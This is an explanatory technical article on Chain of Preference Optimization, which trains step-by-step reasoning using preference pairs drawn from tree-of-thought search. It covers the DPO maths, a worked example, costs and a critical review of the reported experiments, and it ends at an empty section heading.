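# Chain of Preference Optimization: training step-by-step reasoning on tree-of-thought search

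## Chain-of-thought, tree search and learning from preferences

Chain of Preference Optimization (CPO) trains a language model to reason in steps. The model first searches over many possible reasoning steps. Training then makes the steps on the path the search selected more probable relative to the rejected alternatives, so that the model can later answer in a single pass without searching. Zhang, Du and four colleagues from Sea AI Lab and Singapore Management University first described the method in *Chain of Preference Optimization* in June 2024. They revised the paper that October and presented it in December at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

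### One chain of thoughts

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. If the model gives only the final number in an arithmetic problem, it has just those few tokens to get it right. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the model more tokens to work with by placing worked examples before the question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The worked answer calculates that the cans hold six balls, adds 5 + 6 = 11, and then gives 11 as the result. After eight such examples, a large enough model writes out its own steps for the next question, with no retraining.

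Each of these steps is a thought. Write $x$ for the question together with any examples, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the thoughts, $y$ for the answer and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning the model draws the thoughts in order,

$$z_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}),$$

and then draws $y$ from the distribution that follows all of them. The question plus the thoughts written so far make up the state.

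On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematical word problems, CoT more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains. In two control experiments, Wei and colleagues had a model print a row of dots instead of reasoning, or reason only after giving the answer. In both cases accuracy was about the same as without CoT, which suggests that the content of the steps matters and that they have to come before the answer.

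CoT's weakness follows from the same formula. Every thought becomes part of the state on which all later thoughts depend, and the procedure never removes a bad one. Wei and colleagues inspected 50 wrong answers and found that 46% came from chains that were almost correct, with errors such as a miscalculation or a missing step. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that a wrong first step is likely to lead to a wrong final answer, and that recovery is harder on more complex problems. Self-consistency, a common remedy, samples many chains and takes the most frequent answer, but it starts each chain from the question and never compares two ways of continuing the same partial solution.

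### Tree-of-thought

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built their method around that comparison. One of their test problems, the Game of 24, shows how it works. The player gets four numbers and must combine them, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, a good first thought is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The second is 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, and the third is 4 × 6 = 24. Tree-of-thought (ToT) with breadth-first search proceeds as follows:

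1. The thought generator, which is the language model with a suitable prompt, writes up to $k$ candidate next thoughts from every state currently in hand. It can sample them independently, which suits long and varied thoughts, or list them in one go, which avoids duplicates when the thoughts are short.
2. The state evaluator, the same model with another prompt, judges each resulting state. In the Game of 24 it labels the state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" according to whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. It does so three times per candidate, and the labels become a score.
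3. The search keeps the $b$ states with the highest scores and prunes the rest.
4. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of steps, three in this game, and the model writes its answer from the best surviving state.

Yao and colleagues also tried depth-first search, which follows the most promising thought to the end but backtracks if the score drops too low. CPO uses the breadth-first version.

The experiments date from May 2023 and used GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on 100 of the harder puzzles from a public collection. ToT solved 45% of the puzzles when it kept one state at each step and 74% when it kept five. Around 60% of the CoT attempts had already failed after the first equation.

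| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens generated per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| CoT, one chain | 4% | about 67 |
| CoT, 100 chains, success if any is right | 49% | 6,700 |
| ToT, five states kept | 74% | 5,500 |

These figures are out of date. Two years later, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of the puzzles in *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), which used an easier set and a harder one. The Game of 24 was also a favourable case for search. On 100 GSM8K questions, a simple form of ToT raised GPT-4's score from 86% with CoT to 90%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several facts, the gain was one point.

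Tree search also depends on the quality of its evaluator. Self-evaluation removes the need for a separate scoring model, but GPT-4 sometimes pruned correct crossword entries because it did not recognise a rare word. Small models are less reliable evaluators. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested ToT on GSM8K with LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and prompted an untuned copy of the same model to act as the evaluator. Accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.4% when the generating model produced a single chain without search. The same search reached 52.5% with a value function, a network trained on sampled solutions to predict success. This matters for CPO, which relies on self-evaluation by models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

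### What the search costs

CoT generates one thought per step. Breadth-first ToT keeps up to $b$ states and tries $k$ continuations of each, so it generates up to $b \times k$ thoughts per step, plus the text used to evaluate them. With five states, ten continuations of each and three evaluations per continuation, one step requires 50 thoughts and 150 evaluations, and the user never sees most of that text. Yao and colleagues estimate that ToT uses 5 to 100 times as many tokens as CoT overall, depending on the task and settings.

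Some of tree search's extra accuracy comes from generating more tokens. On GSM8K, Feng and colleagues let CoT use a comparable number, about 500, by sampling several chains and weighting the answers with a learned reward model. CoT then scored 52.3%, almost the same as the best tree search. On the Game of 24, tree search kept a clear lead, scoring 71.3% against 50.6% for CoT with a similar number of tokens.

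A larger token budget does not reliably help, either. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, compared two later search methods on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. One merges similar branches and used about 2,000 tokens per problem whether its limit was 3,000 or 10,000. The other estimates the value of each branch from repeated trial runs, and with 3,000 tokens it produced no answer on up to 74% of the problems in Math500, a harder mathematics benchmark. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports that continuations from the same state often mean the same thing, so part of the computation is repetition.

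### Training on preferences

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability the model assigns to each of these texts. In preference data, each example instead consists of an input $x$, a preferred text $y_w$ and a dispreferred text $y_l$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for "winning" and "losing".

The established way to use such comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages after the data collection. Developers first fit a reward model $r(x, y)$, which gives each text a score. They usually assume, following a statistical model named after Bradley and Terry, that the probability of preferring one text to another depends on the difference between their scores:

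$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability; equal scores give one half. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

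Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data set and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the initial policy. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from that copy by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing texts unlike any that the reward model was trained to score, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

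Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy takes the reference model and shifts probability towards high-reward texts. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible text and so is too expensive to compute in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

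$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same $x$, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of each recorded preference in terms of the policy alone. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a text. Maximising the likelihood of the data then means minimising the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

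$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

The loss for the whole data set is the average over all its pairs.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the dispreferred text, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhang and colleagues use.

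The gradient of this loss pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weights could make the model's text degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of $y_w$ and $y_l$, so it can fall even while $y_w$ becomes less probable, provided that the log-probability of $y_l$ falls by more.

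DPO was first used to learn from human judgements, but its formula works with rankings from any source. CPO gets its rankings from a tree search.

### From search to training

ToT requires computation for search on every question, whereas training requires computation only once. Can training give a model the benefit of search, so that it needs to generate only a single chain?

The idea of training a model on the results of search is older than reasoning in language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration for games. A tree search (the expert) finds strong moves, a neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides the next round of search. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) applied expert iteration to language models. In one variant, the model wrote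 several full solutions to each problem, a reward model picked the best one, and the model was then trained on the selected solutions with supervised learning.

Feng and colleagues brought tree search over thoughts into this loop. They ran the search on the training questions, kept the successful paths as a set $\mathcal{D}^+$ and fine-tuned the policy to imitate them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \mathcal{D}^+}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

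One round of this training raised the single-chain accuracy of LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K from 41.4% to 47.9%. The search that supplied the training paths scored 51.9%, so the trained model achieved somewhat more than half of the search's gain without searching. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the tree search, because a simpler method, which samples up to 100 ordinary chains per question and trains on the correct ones, reached 47.5%.

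Zhang and colleagues call this approach TS-SFT, for tree-search supervised fine-tuning, and use it as their main baseline. Their version is simpler than the original because it takes its paths from ToT with self-evaluation, which requires neither a learned value function nor correct answers to the training questions.

TS-SFT trains the policy only on the selected path. If the search tried ten thoughts at some state and one ended up on the final path, the other nine are not used in the loss, even though the model has already generated and evaluated them. Raising the probability of the selected thought lowers the total probability of all other texts, but it does not specifically target the plausible alternatives rejected during the search. Feng and colleagues used unsuccessful paths to train their value function, but this helps only if the search runs again at inference time.

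Zhang and colleagues treat rejected thoughts as evidence about what to avoid. CPO pairs them with the selected thought at the same state and trains on each pair with the DPO loss. But rejected thoughts are not always worth keeping. When continuations from one state are near-duplicates, a rejected thought may be no worse than the selected one, and a noisy evaluator will reject some good steps.

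## How CPO works, and the translation method with the same initials

CPO builds its training pairs by running a tree search on a set of training questions. It doesn't need the correct answers to these questions, because the model's own judgements determine which thoughts count as good.

### Generating and judging thoughts

The search is breadth-first ToT. Its input $x$ contains four worked examples and the question. From each state $s_{i-1} = [x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}]$, the model samples $k$ candidates for the next thought. Zhang and colleagues use $k = 10$. The steps in the worked examples are numbered, so the model starts each thought with a label such as "Step 1," and the program stops generation when the next label appears. In question answering, a thought is typically a sub-question and its answer.

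The ten candidates differ only because sampling is random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at low values the model nearly always picks its most probable tokens. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.9 for SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic word problems, and to 0.4 for their other six datasets. At 0.4, many of the ten candidates are probably similar or even identical.

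The same model then judges each candidate. Its prompt contains a general instruction to judge whether the thought helps to answer the question, partially or directly, along with some example judgements, the question and every thought in the new state. The model is not asked whether the thought is true, although a good judge would presumably take that into account. It writes a justification and then the label "likely", worth 10, or "impossible", worth 1.

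A single judgement is noisy and can depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, so the program shuffles the examples and repeats the judgement. The sample command that Zhang and colleagues published with their code uses five judgements. If $m$ of the five labels are "likely", the total is $10m + (5 - m) = 5 + 9m$, so it can only be 5, 14, 23, 32, 41 or 50. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as an average, but most of the numbers in their diagrams are these totals, which give the same ranking.

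The search keeps the five states with the highest scores and extends each with ten new thoughts. From the second step onwards, it chooses five states from up to 50 candidates. There are only six possible scores, so some candidates are bound to tie, and Zhang and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties.

The search ends when a thought contains the phrase "so the final answer is:". The scores at this last step determine which path it returns.

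With these settings, a three-step search generates 10 + 50 + 50 = 110 thoughts and 550 judgements for one question, while a CoT chain of the same length has three thoughts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that producing the training data takes a lot of time.

### Turning the tree into pairs

Every thought on a selected path becomes a preferred thought, $z_i^w$. Its siblings are the other thoughts that the model generated from the same parent state, $s_{i-1}^w$. Each sibling that is not on any selected path becomes a dispreferred thought, $z_i^l$, and forms a pair with $z_i^w$.

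A sibling is dispreferred whether or not the search pruned it. It can survive the pruning and lead to several further steps, but still be dispreferred because another path won. It can even have the higher score. In one diagram by Zhang and colleagues, the preferred thought has a score of 23 and one of its siblings has 32. If these are totals of five judgements, the model rated the preferred thought "likely" twice and the dispreferred one "likely" three times.

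Zhang and colleagues set the scores aside because an intermediate score is used only to decide whether the search continues from a state, while the final selection also reflects where the thought led.

But the final selection also depends on self-evaluation and determines the labels at every level of the tree. If the selected path starts with a false statement, the rule marks that statement as preferred and any true siblings as dispreferred. The procedure never compares the final answer with a correct one, so the faulty pairs go into training along with the sound ones.

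The rule also leaves out much of the tree. The two thoughts in a pair must have the same parent, and that parent must lie on a selected path. In the three-step search above, with one selected path, only 30 of the 110 thoughts qualify. These are the three preferred thoughts and their 27 siblings, which make 27 pairs. Like TS-SFT, CPO discards the other 80 thoughts, which belong to branches that the search explored and then abandoned.

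### A worked example

One question in the paper asks for the nickname of the easternmost US state. ToT first identified the state as Maine and then gave its nickname, the Pine Tree State. The tree below adds a step for the final answer and has three thoughts per search state instead of ten. The sibling thoughts marked "invented" are not from the paper.

```
What is the nickname of the easternmost US state?
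├── a1  Which state is the easternmost? Maine.                 selected
│   ├── a2  What is Maine's nickname? The Pine Tree State.     selected
│   │   ├── a3  So the final answer is: The Pine Tree State.   selected
│   │   ├── b3  So the final answer is: Maine.                 invented
│   │   └── c3  So the final answer is: Augusta.               invented
│   ├── b2  What is the capital of Maine? Augusta.             invented
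│   └── c2  What is Maine's nickname? The Lobster State.       invented
├── b1  Which state is the easternmost? Florida.               invented
└── c1  Which state lies furthest east? Maine.                 invented
```

The selected path has three thoughts with two siblings each, which gives six pairs:

| State | Preferred thought | Dispreferred thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | a1 | b1, c1 |
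| Question, a1 | a2 | b2, c2 |
| Question, a1, a2 | a3 | b3, c3 |

Some of these pairs are more useful than others. Preferring a1 to b1 corrects a factual error. The choice between a2 and b2 is about what to ask next. Augusta is the capital of Maine, but knowing this does not help. By the third step the reasoning is complete, and the model only has to report the right part of it.

The pair of a1 and c1 is useless because both thoughts are correct, so training on them pushes the model to prefer one wording to another. If the two thoughts were identical, their terms in the loss would cancel and the pair would have no effect.

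Suppose the search had also kept c1 and found the nickname from there. None of the thoughts after c1 would appear in a pair, because their parent is not on the selected path. Thoughts after b1 are excluded for the same reason. Training makes the model less likely to write "Florida", but includes no example of how to recover after writing it.

The trained model's chain for this question has the same three steps as the selected path. It followed the search less closely on another question in the paper, which asks when the author of "Annabel Lee" enlisted in the army. ToT went straight to Edgar Allan Poe's enlistment, but the trained model first gave the date of his death, which is irrelevant, and then an enlistment date.

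### The loss for one step

CPO applies the DPO loss to each pair, with the parent state as the input and single thoughts as the texts to compare:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_i^w \mid s_{i-1}^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_i^w \mid s_{i-1}^w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_i^l \mid s_{i-1}^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_i^l \mid s_{i-1}^w)}\right).$$

The full objective averages $\mathcal{L}_i$ over the pairs from all steps and all questions.

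The probability of a thought is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Earlier thoughts serve only as context in this calculation, but each is the preferred thought in its own pairs.

Take the pair of a2 and b2, with $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of a2 by 0.5 and lowers that of b2 by 1.5. This makes a2 about 1.65 times as probable as before and leaves b2 with about 22% of its original probability. The loss falls from its starting value of 0.693 to

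$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times (-1.5)\big) = -\log \sigma(0.2) \approx 0.598.$$

Log-ratios of −0.5 and −2.5 would give the same loss, with a2 less probable than at the start. This is a realistic concern because DPO typically works by making the dispreferred text less probable, not by making the preferred text more probable, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for its widely used fine-tuning library TRL. In CPO, however, the preferred thought occurs in every pair from its state, while each sibling occurs in only one, so the updates that raise the preferred thought's probability add up.

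With such a small $\beta$, the loss falls slowly. The weight of a pair in the gradient is $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the number inside $\sigma$ in the loss. In the example, the weight drops only from 0.050 to 0.045. To reduce the loss on this pair to 0.1, training would have to widen the gap between the log-ratios from 2 to about 22.5.

### Training settings

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B. In the main experiments, they trained each model separately on each dataset, using fewer than 300 questions. About 200 questions yielded an average of 6,531 pairs, or about 33 per question. One selected path of three or four steps, with nine siblings per step, would produce roughly that many.

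They did not update all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In place of a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Zhang and colleagues set the rank $r$ to 8 and $\alpha$ to 16. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Without the correction, the network is identical to the reference model, so there is no need to store a second copy.

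The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and the batch size was 32. At that batch size, 6,531 pairs give about 204 updates per epoch (one pass through the data). Training ran for up to four epochs and stopped early depending on performance on a validation set. If "performance" means accuracy, the experiments did use correct answers for early stopping.

After training, the model receives a question with worked examples and writes one chain, always choosing the most probable next token.

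The sample command in the published code generates 15 thoughts per state and keeps 3 states, whereas the paper reports generating 10 and keeping 5, so it is worth checking these search settings before repeating the experiment.

### Contrastive Preference Optimization

Another method already used the initials CPO. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues) introduced it for machine translation in January 2024, five months before Chain of Preference Optimization appeared. Automatic quality metrics had rated many human reference translations below translations by strong models, so imitating the references would limit a model's quality.

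For each source sentence, Xu and colleagues therefore took three translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they wanted to improve. Two metrics scored them. The best became the preferred text $y_w$ and the worst the dispreferred text $y_l$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

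The first term is the DPO loss without the reference model, which saves memory and time. The second rewards the model for giving the preferred translation a high probability.

Training on about 22,000 sentence pairs produced ALMA-R. It beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on all three metrics when translating out of English, but was slightly behind on two of them when translating into English. Two of the three metrics were also used to select the training data, but human ratings improved as well, rising from an average of 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6 on 400 Chinese sentences.

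| | CPO | Contrastive Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Unit compared | Thoughts from the same state | Whole translations of a sentence |
| Source of preference | Tree search with self-evaluation | Mainly automatic quality metrics |
| Loss | DPO with a reference model | DPO without one, plus a likelihood term |
| Purpose | Better reasoning without search | Better translation |

Feng, Ram and colleagues, in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, use the same initials for yet another method.

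The shared initials can lead someone to use the wrong trainer. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists TRL's `CPOTrainer` as an implementation of the translation method. It accepts preference data in general, so it could train on pairs of thoughts without any warning that the loss is wrong. To use Chain of Preference Optimization, a user can run the tree search first and then TRL's `DPOTrainer`, with the parent state as the prompt, the preferred thought as "chosen" and its sibling as "rejected". `DPOTrainer` uses the starting model as the reference model by default.

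## What the experiments on seven datasets found

Zhang and colleagues tested CPO on LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B. All three models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons between methods are more useful, because every method started from the same models, and TS-SFT and CPO both used training data from the same kind of search.

### Tasks and test sets

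Bamboogle, WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA contain questions that require several facts to answer. In Fever, Feverous and Vitaminc, the model judges whether a claim is true. SVAMP contains arithmetic problems. Because ToT is slow, Zhang and colleagues limited each test set to 300 randomly chosen items, or used the whole set if it was smaller. They ran every experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

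Zhang and colleagues picked these tasks because ToT did better than CoT on them. That makes sense for a method that learns from ToT, but it leaves open how well CPO works when search is no better than a single chain, as Feng and colleagues found for LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K. In their October revision, Zhang and colleagues added the small range of tasks to their limitations. They had not tested CPO on translation, text classification or software engineering, or with models that process images.

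### Accuracy

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent.

| Model | CoT | TS-SFT | ToT | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 36.0 | 38.3 | 39.1 | 40.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0 | 45.8 | 47.8 | 49.1 |

CPO beat CoT in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by 4.3 points on average. The gain averaged 7.3 points on SVAMP, 4.5 on fact verification and 2.9 on question answering.

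CPO beat TS-SFT by an average of 2.7 points. It scored higher in 19 of the 21 comparisons, tied in one and lost one by 0.3 points. Its largest lead, 10.3 points for Mistral-7B on SVAMP, arose mostly because TS-SFT lowered the untrained model's score from 65.3% to 59.0%, while CPO raised it to 69.3%. Without this result, the average lead would be 2.3 points.

CPO beat ToT in 13 of the 21 comparisons. It won all three on SVAMP and seven of nine on fact verification, but only three of nine on question answering. It trailed ToT on Bamboogle with every model. The widest gap was on WikiMultiHopQA with LLaMA2-13B, where ToT added 8.0 points to the CoT score and CPO added 2.0.

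### How a single chain can beat the search

CPO can score higher than ToT even though it learns from ToT's choices. One likely reason is that training pools many noisy judgements. Suppose the search picks the better of two kinds of thought only 60% of the time. A model trained on thousands of these choices can learn which kind is picked more often and write that kind nearly every time. This works only if the errors are random. If the evaluator consistently favours a bad kind of thought, training will reinforce the mistake.

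Sampling may also partly explain why CPO beat ToT in some cases. ToT samples its thoughts at random, and a wrong one can stay in the search if the evaluator gives it a high score, whereas the trained model always picks the most probable next token. Zhang and colleagues used their highest temperature, 0.9, on SVAMP, the dataset where CPO beat ToT with all three models.

CPO also trained on up to a few hundred questions meant to represent the task, while ToT was given four worked examples. Some of CPO's gain may come from learning to stick to the question. When asked for the nickname of the easternmost US state, the untrained model wrote about a prize-winning scientist at MIT and gave her father's name as the answer. A model that stops doing this will score higher even if its reasoning is otherwise no better. TS-SFT can also teach a model to stick to the question, so this would explain part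 of CPO's lead over CoT better than its lead over TS-SFT.

Zhang and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

### What the training costs

After training, LLaMA2-7B took 37.9 seconds per question on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 37.4 seconds before training. ToT took 29 minutes.

| Model | CPO, seconds per question | ToT, seconds per question | Ratio | Search on 200 training questions |
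|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 37.9 | 1,749.1 | 46 | 97 GPU-hours |
| LLaMA2-13B | 56.2 | 2,186.9 | 39 | 121 GPU-hours |
| Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 4,229.4 | 88 | 235 GPU-hours |

Overall, CPO was 57.5 times faster than ToT. The last column is an estimate that assumes the search takes as long on a training question as on a test question.

For LLaMA2-7B, the search on 200 training questions pays for itself after

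$$N = \frac{200 \times 1749.1}{1749.1 - 37.9} \approx 204$$

questions. Fine-tuning comes on top, but each GPU-hour of it adds only about two questions to the total. A user with fewer than 200 questions would therefore do better to run ToT on them directly. The main experiments used a separate model for each dataset, so the cost also recurs with every new task. For LLaMA2-7B, the seven searches would add up to about 680 GPU-hours.

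CPO never saves computation compared with CoT, but the GPU-hours it uses lead to higher accuracy. TS-SFT, its main competitor, needs the same search, so it also requires most of the computation that CPO does.

These times depend heavily on the software. Over half a minute is slow for a chain of a few sentences, and faster software could speed up both methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest speeding up the search with techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

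### More questions, mixed data and repeated rounds

CPO made the models worse when there were too few training questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two datasets and two sizes of LLaMA2.

| Training questions | Bamboogle, 7B | Bamboogle, 13B | Fever, 7B | Fever, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6 | 48.0 | 45.8 | 48.2 |
| 40 | 25.7 | 42.8 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| 80 | 27.1 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 46.8 |
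| 120 | 31.7 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| 160 | 31.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 50.2 |
| 200 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 53.2 | 49.2 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the dip to overfitting, meaning the model learns peculiarities of the few questions it trains on. Early stopping should have limited this, but evidently did not prevent it. All four columns recover by 120 questions, so someone who tried CPO on only 50 could easily conclude, wrongly, that it wasn't worth using.

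Training on several datasets together improved CPO's results on Bamboogle. LLaMA2-7B scored 32.0% after CPO training on Bamboogle data alone, and 35.2% after training on all three question-answering sets. Adding the other four datasets left the score at 35.2%. That is higher than the 33.6% from ToT, so CPO may be able to do better than it did in the main experiments. TS-SFT scored 30.4% with Bamboogle data alone, 31.2% with the three question-answering sets and 29.6% with all seven datasets. It is unclear whether CPO benefited from the variety or from having more questions, since pooling datasets would normally increase both.

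Zhang and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure, using the model from each round to run the search for the next. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B on Bamboogle:

| Model | Accuracy with CoT | Accuracy with ToT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| After one round of CPO | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| After two rounds | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| After three rounds | 31.2% | not reported |

After two rounds, search was no longer more accurate than a single chain, and the third round made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the model's outputs less varied, so the search has fewer alternatives. Their other sequence, one round of TS-SFT followed by two of CPO, partly supports this. TS-SFT lowered ToT accuracy from 33.6% to 30.4%, and CoT accuracy reached only 31.2% by the end.

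Repeated preference training can keep improving reasoning for longer than it did here. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) reports that Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over repeated rounds. Pang and colleagues trained a much larger model and used the correct answers to decide which chains to prefer. Correct answers still provide useful training information after the model's own search stops doing so.

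### ReST and self-rewarding

The October revision added two more baselines. In reinforced self-training (ReST), a model generates texts and then trains on those that a reward model scores highest. In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own answers and trains on the resulting preferences, but this method first requires some labelled examples.

CPO uses neither a reward model nor labels, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both in ReST with CPO's self-evaluation prompt. ReST then averaged 37.2% on LLaMA2-7B, 42.0% on LLaMA2-13B and 45.4% on Mistral-7B, and self-rewarding averaged 37.5%, 42.8% and 45.9% on the same models. CPO beat both methods in all 21 combinations of model and dataset.

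The new baselines score close to TS-SFT, so they are no harder to beat. They also lack components that the original methods depend on. The comparison suggests that CPO makes better use of self-evaluation, but a good reward model or labelled examples could change the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of training without labels. A developer could write safety rules and have the model train itself to follow them, but someone with malicious aims could use the method just as easily.

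### Statistical strength

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ test items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 2.9 points for 300 items when accuracy is near 50%. For Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, it is about 4.2 points at an accuracy of 32%. With LLaMA2-7B, CPO scored 32.0% on Bamboogle and TS-SFT scored 30.4%, a difference of two questions.

Comparing two methods on the same items removes some of this noise. If the methods differ in correctness on a fraction $d$ of the $n$ items, the standard error of the gap between them is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. If $d$ is 20%, the standard error is 2.6 points for a dataset with 300 test items and 4.0 for Bamboogle, so most of the individual differences are too small to distinguish from noise.

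The averages over seven datasets are more reliable. Under the same assumption, their standard error is about 1.1 points:

- CPO's leads over CoT, from 3.8 to 4.9 points, are well outside the noise.
- Its leads over TS-SFT, from 2.1 to 3.3 points, are two to three standard errors. They also point the same way on all seven datasets when averaged over the models.
- The differences from ToT, from −0.6 to 1.8 points, could be due to chance.

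This calculation covers only the choice of test questions. It leaves out the variation between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues mark 16 of the 21 results as significantly better than TS-SFT, with p < 0.01, but do not name the test. One of the 16 is the two-question lead on Bamboogle. A sign test, which counts the questions that only one of the two methods got right, cannot produce a p-value that low here. In the most favourable case, CPO answers two extra questions correctly and loses none, which gives a one-sided p of $(1/2)^2 = 0.25$. Pooling the three seeds would raise the lead to six questions and lower p to $(1/2)^6$, or about 0.016, which is still above 0.01.

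The test may instead have measured how much the scores varied between seeds. A low p-value would then mean that the lead reappears when the experiment runs again on the same questions, but it would not show that the lead holds on new ones.

### Where the Bamboogle training questions came from

The experiment on training-set size used up to 200 questions for Bamboogle. But the dataset's page on Hugging Face, *Bamboogle*, lists only 125 questions, all in a test split. Zhang and colleagues say they tested on every available item when a dataset had fewer than 300. If they followed that rule here, all 125 questions were in the test set.

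At least 75 of the 200 training questions must therefore have come from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the source or say whether the rest overlapped with the test set. *CPO*, the guide to their published code, gives a sample command for Bamboogle with a switch for training mode, but does not explain which questions that mode loads.

An overlap between the training and test questions would inflate the score less here than in ordinary supervised training, because CPO never uses the correct answers. But the model could still have memorised the answers found by the search, and its score would then overstate how well it handles new questions.

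The main result does not depend on Bamboogle, because the other six datasets are large enough to supply separate training and test questions. The tests of mixed data and repeated rounds used only Bamboogle for testing. The gain from mixing data amounts to four of its 125 questions, and the drop in the third round amounts to three.

### Right answers and sound steps

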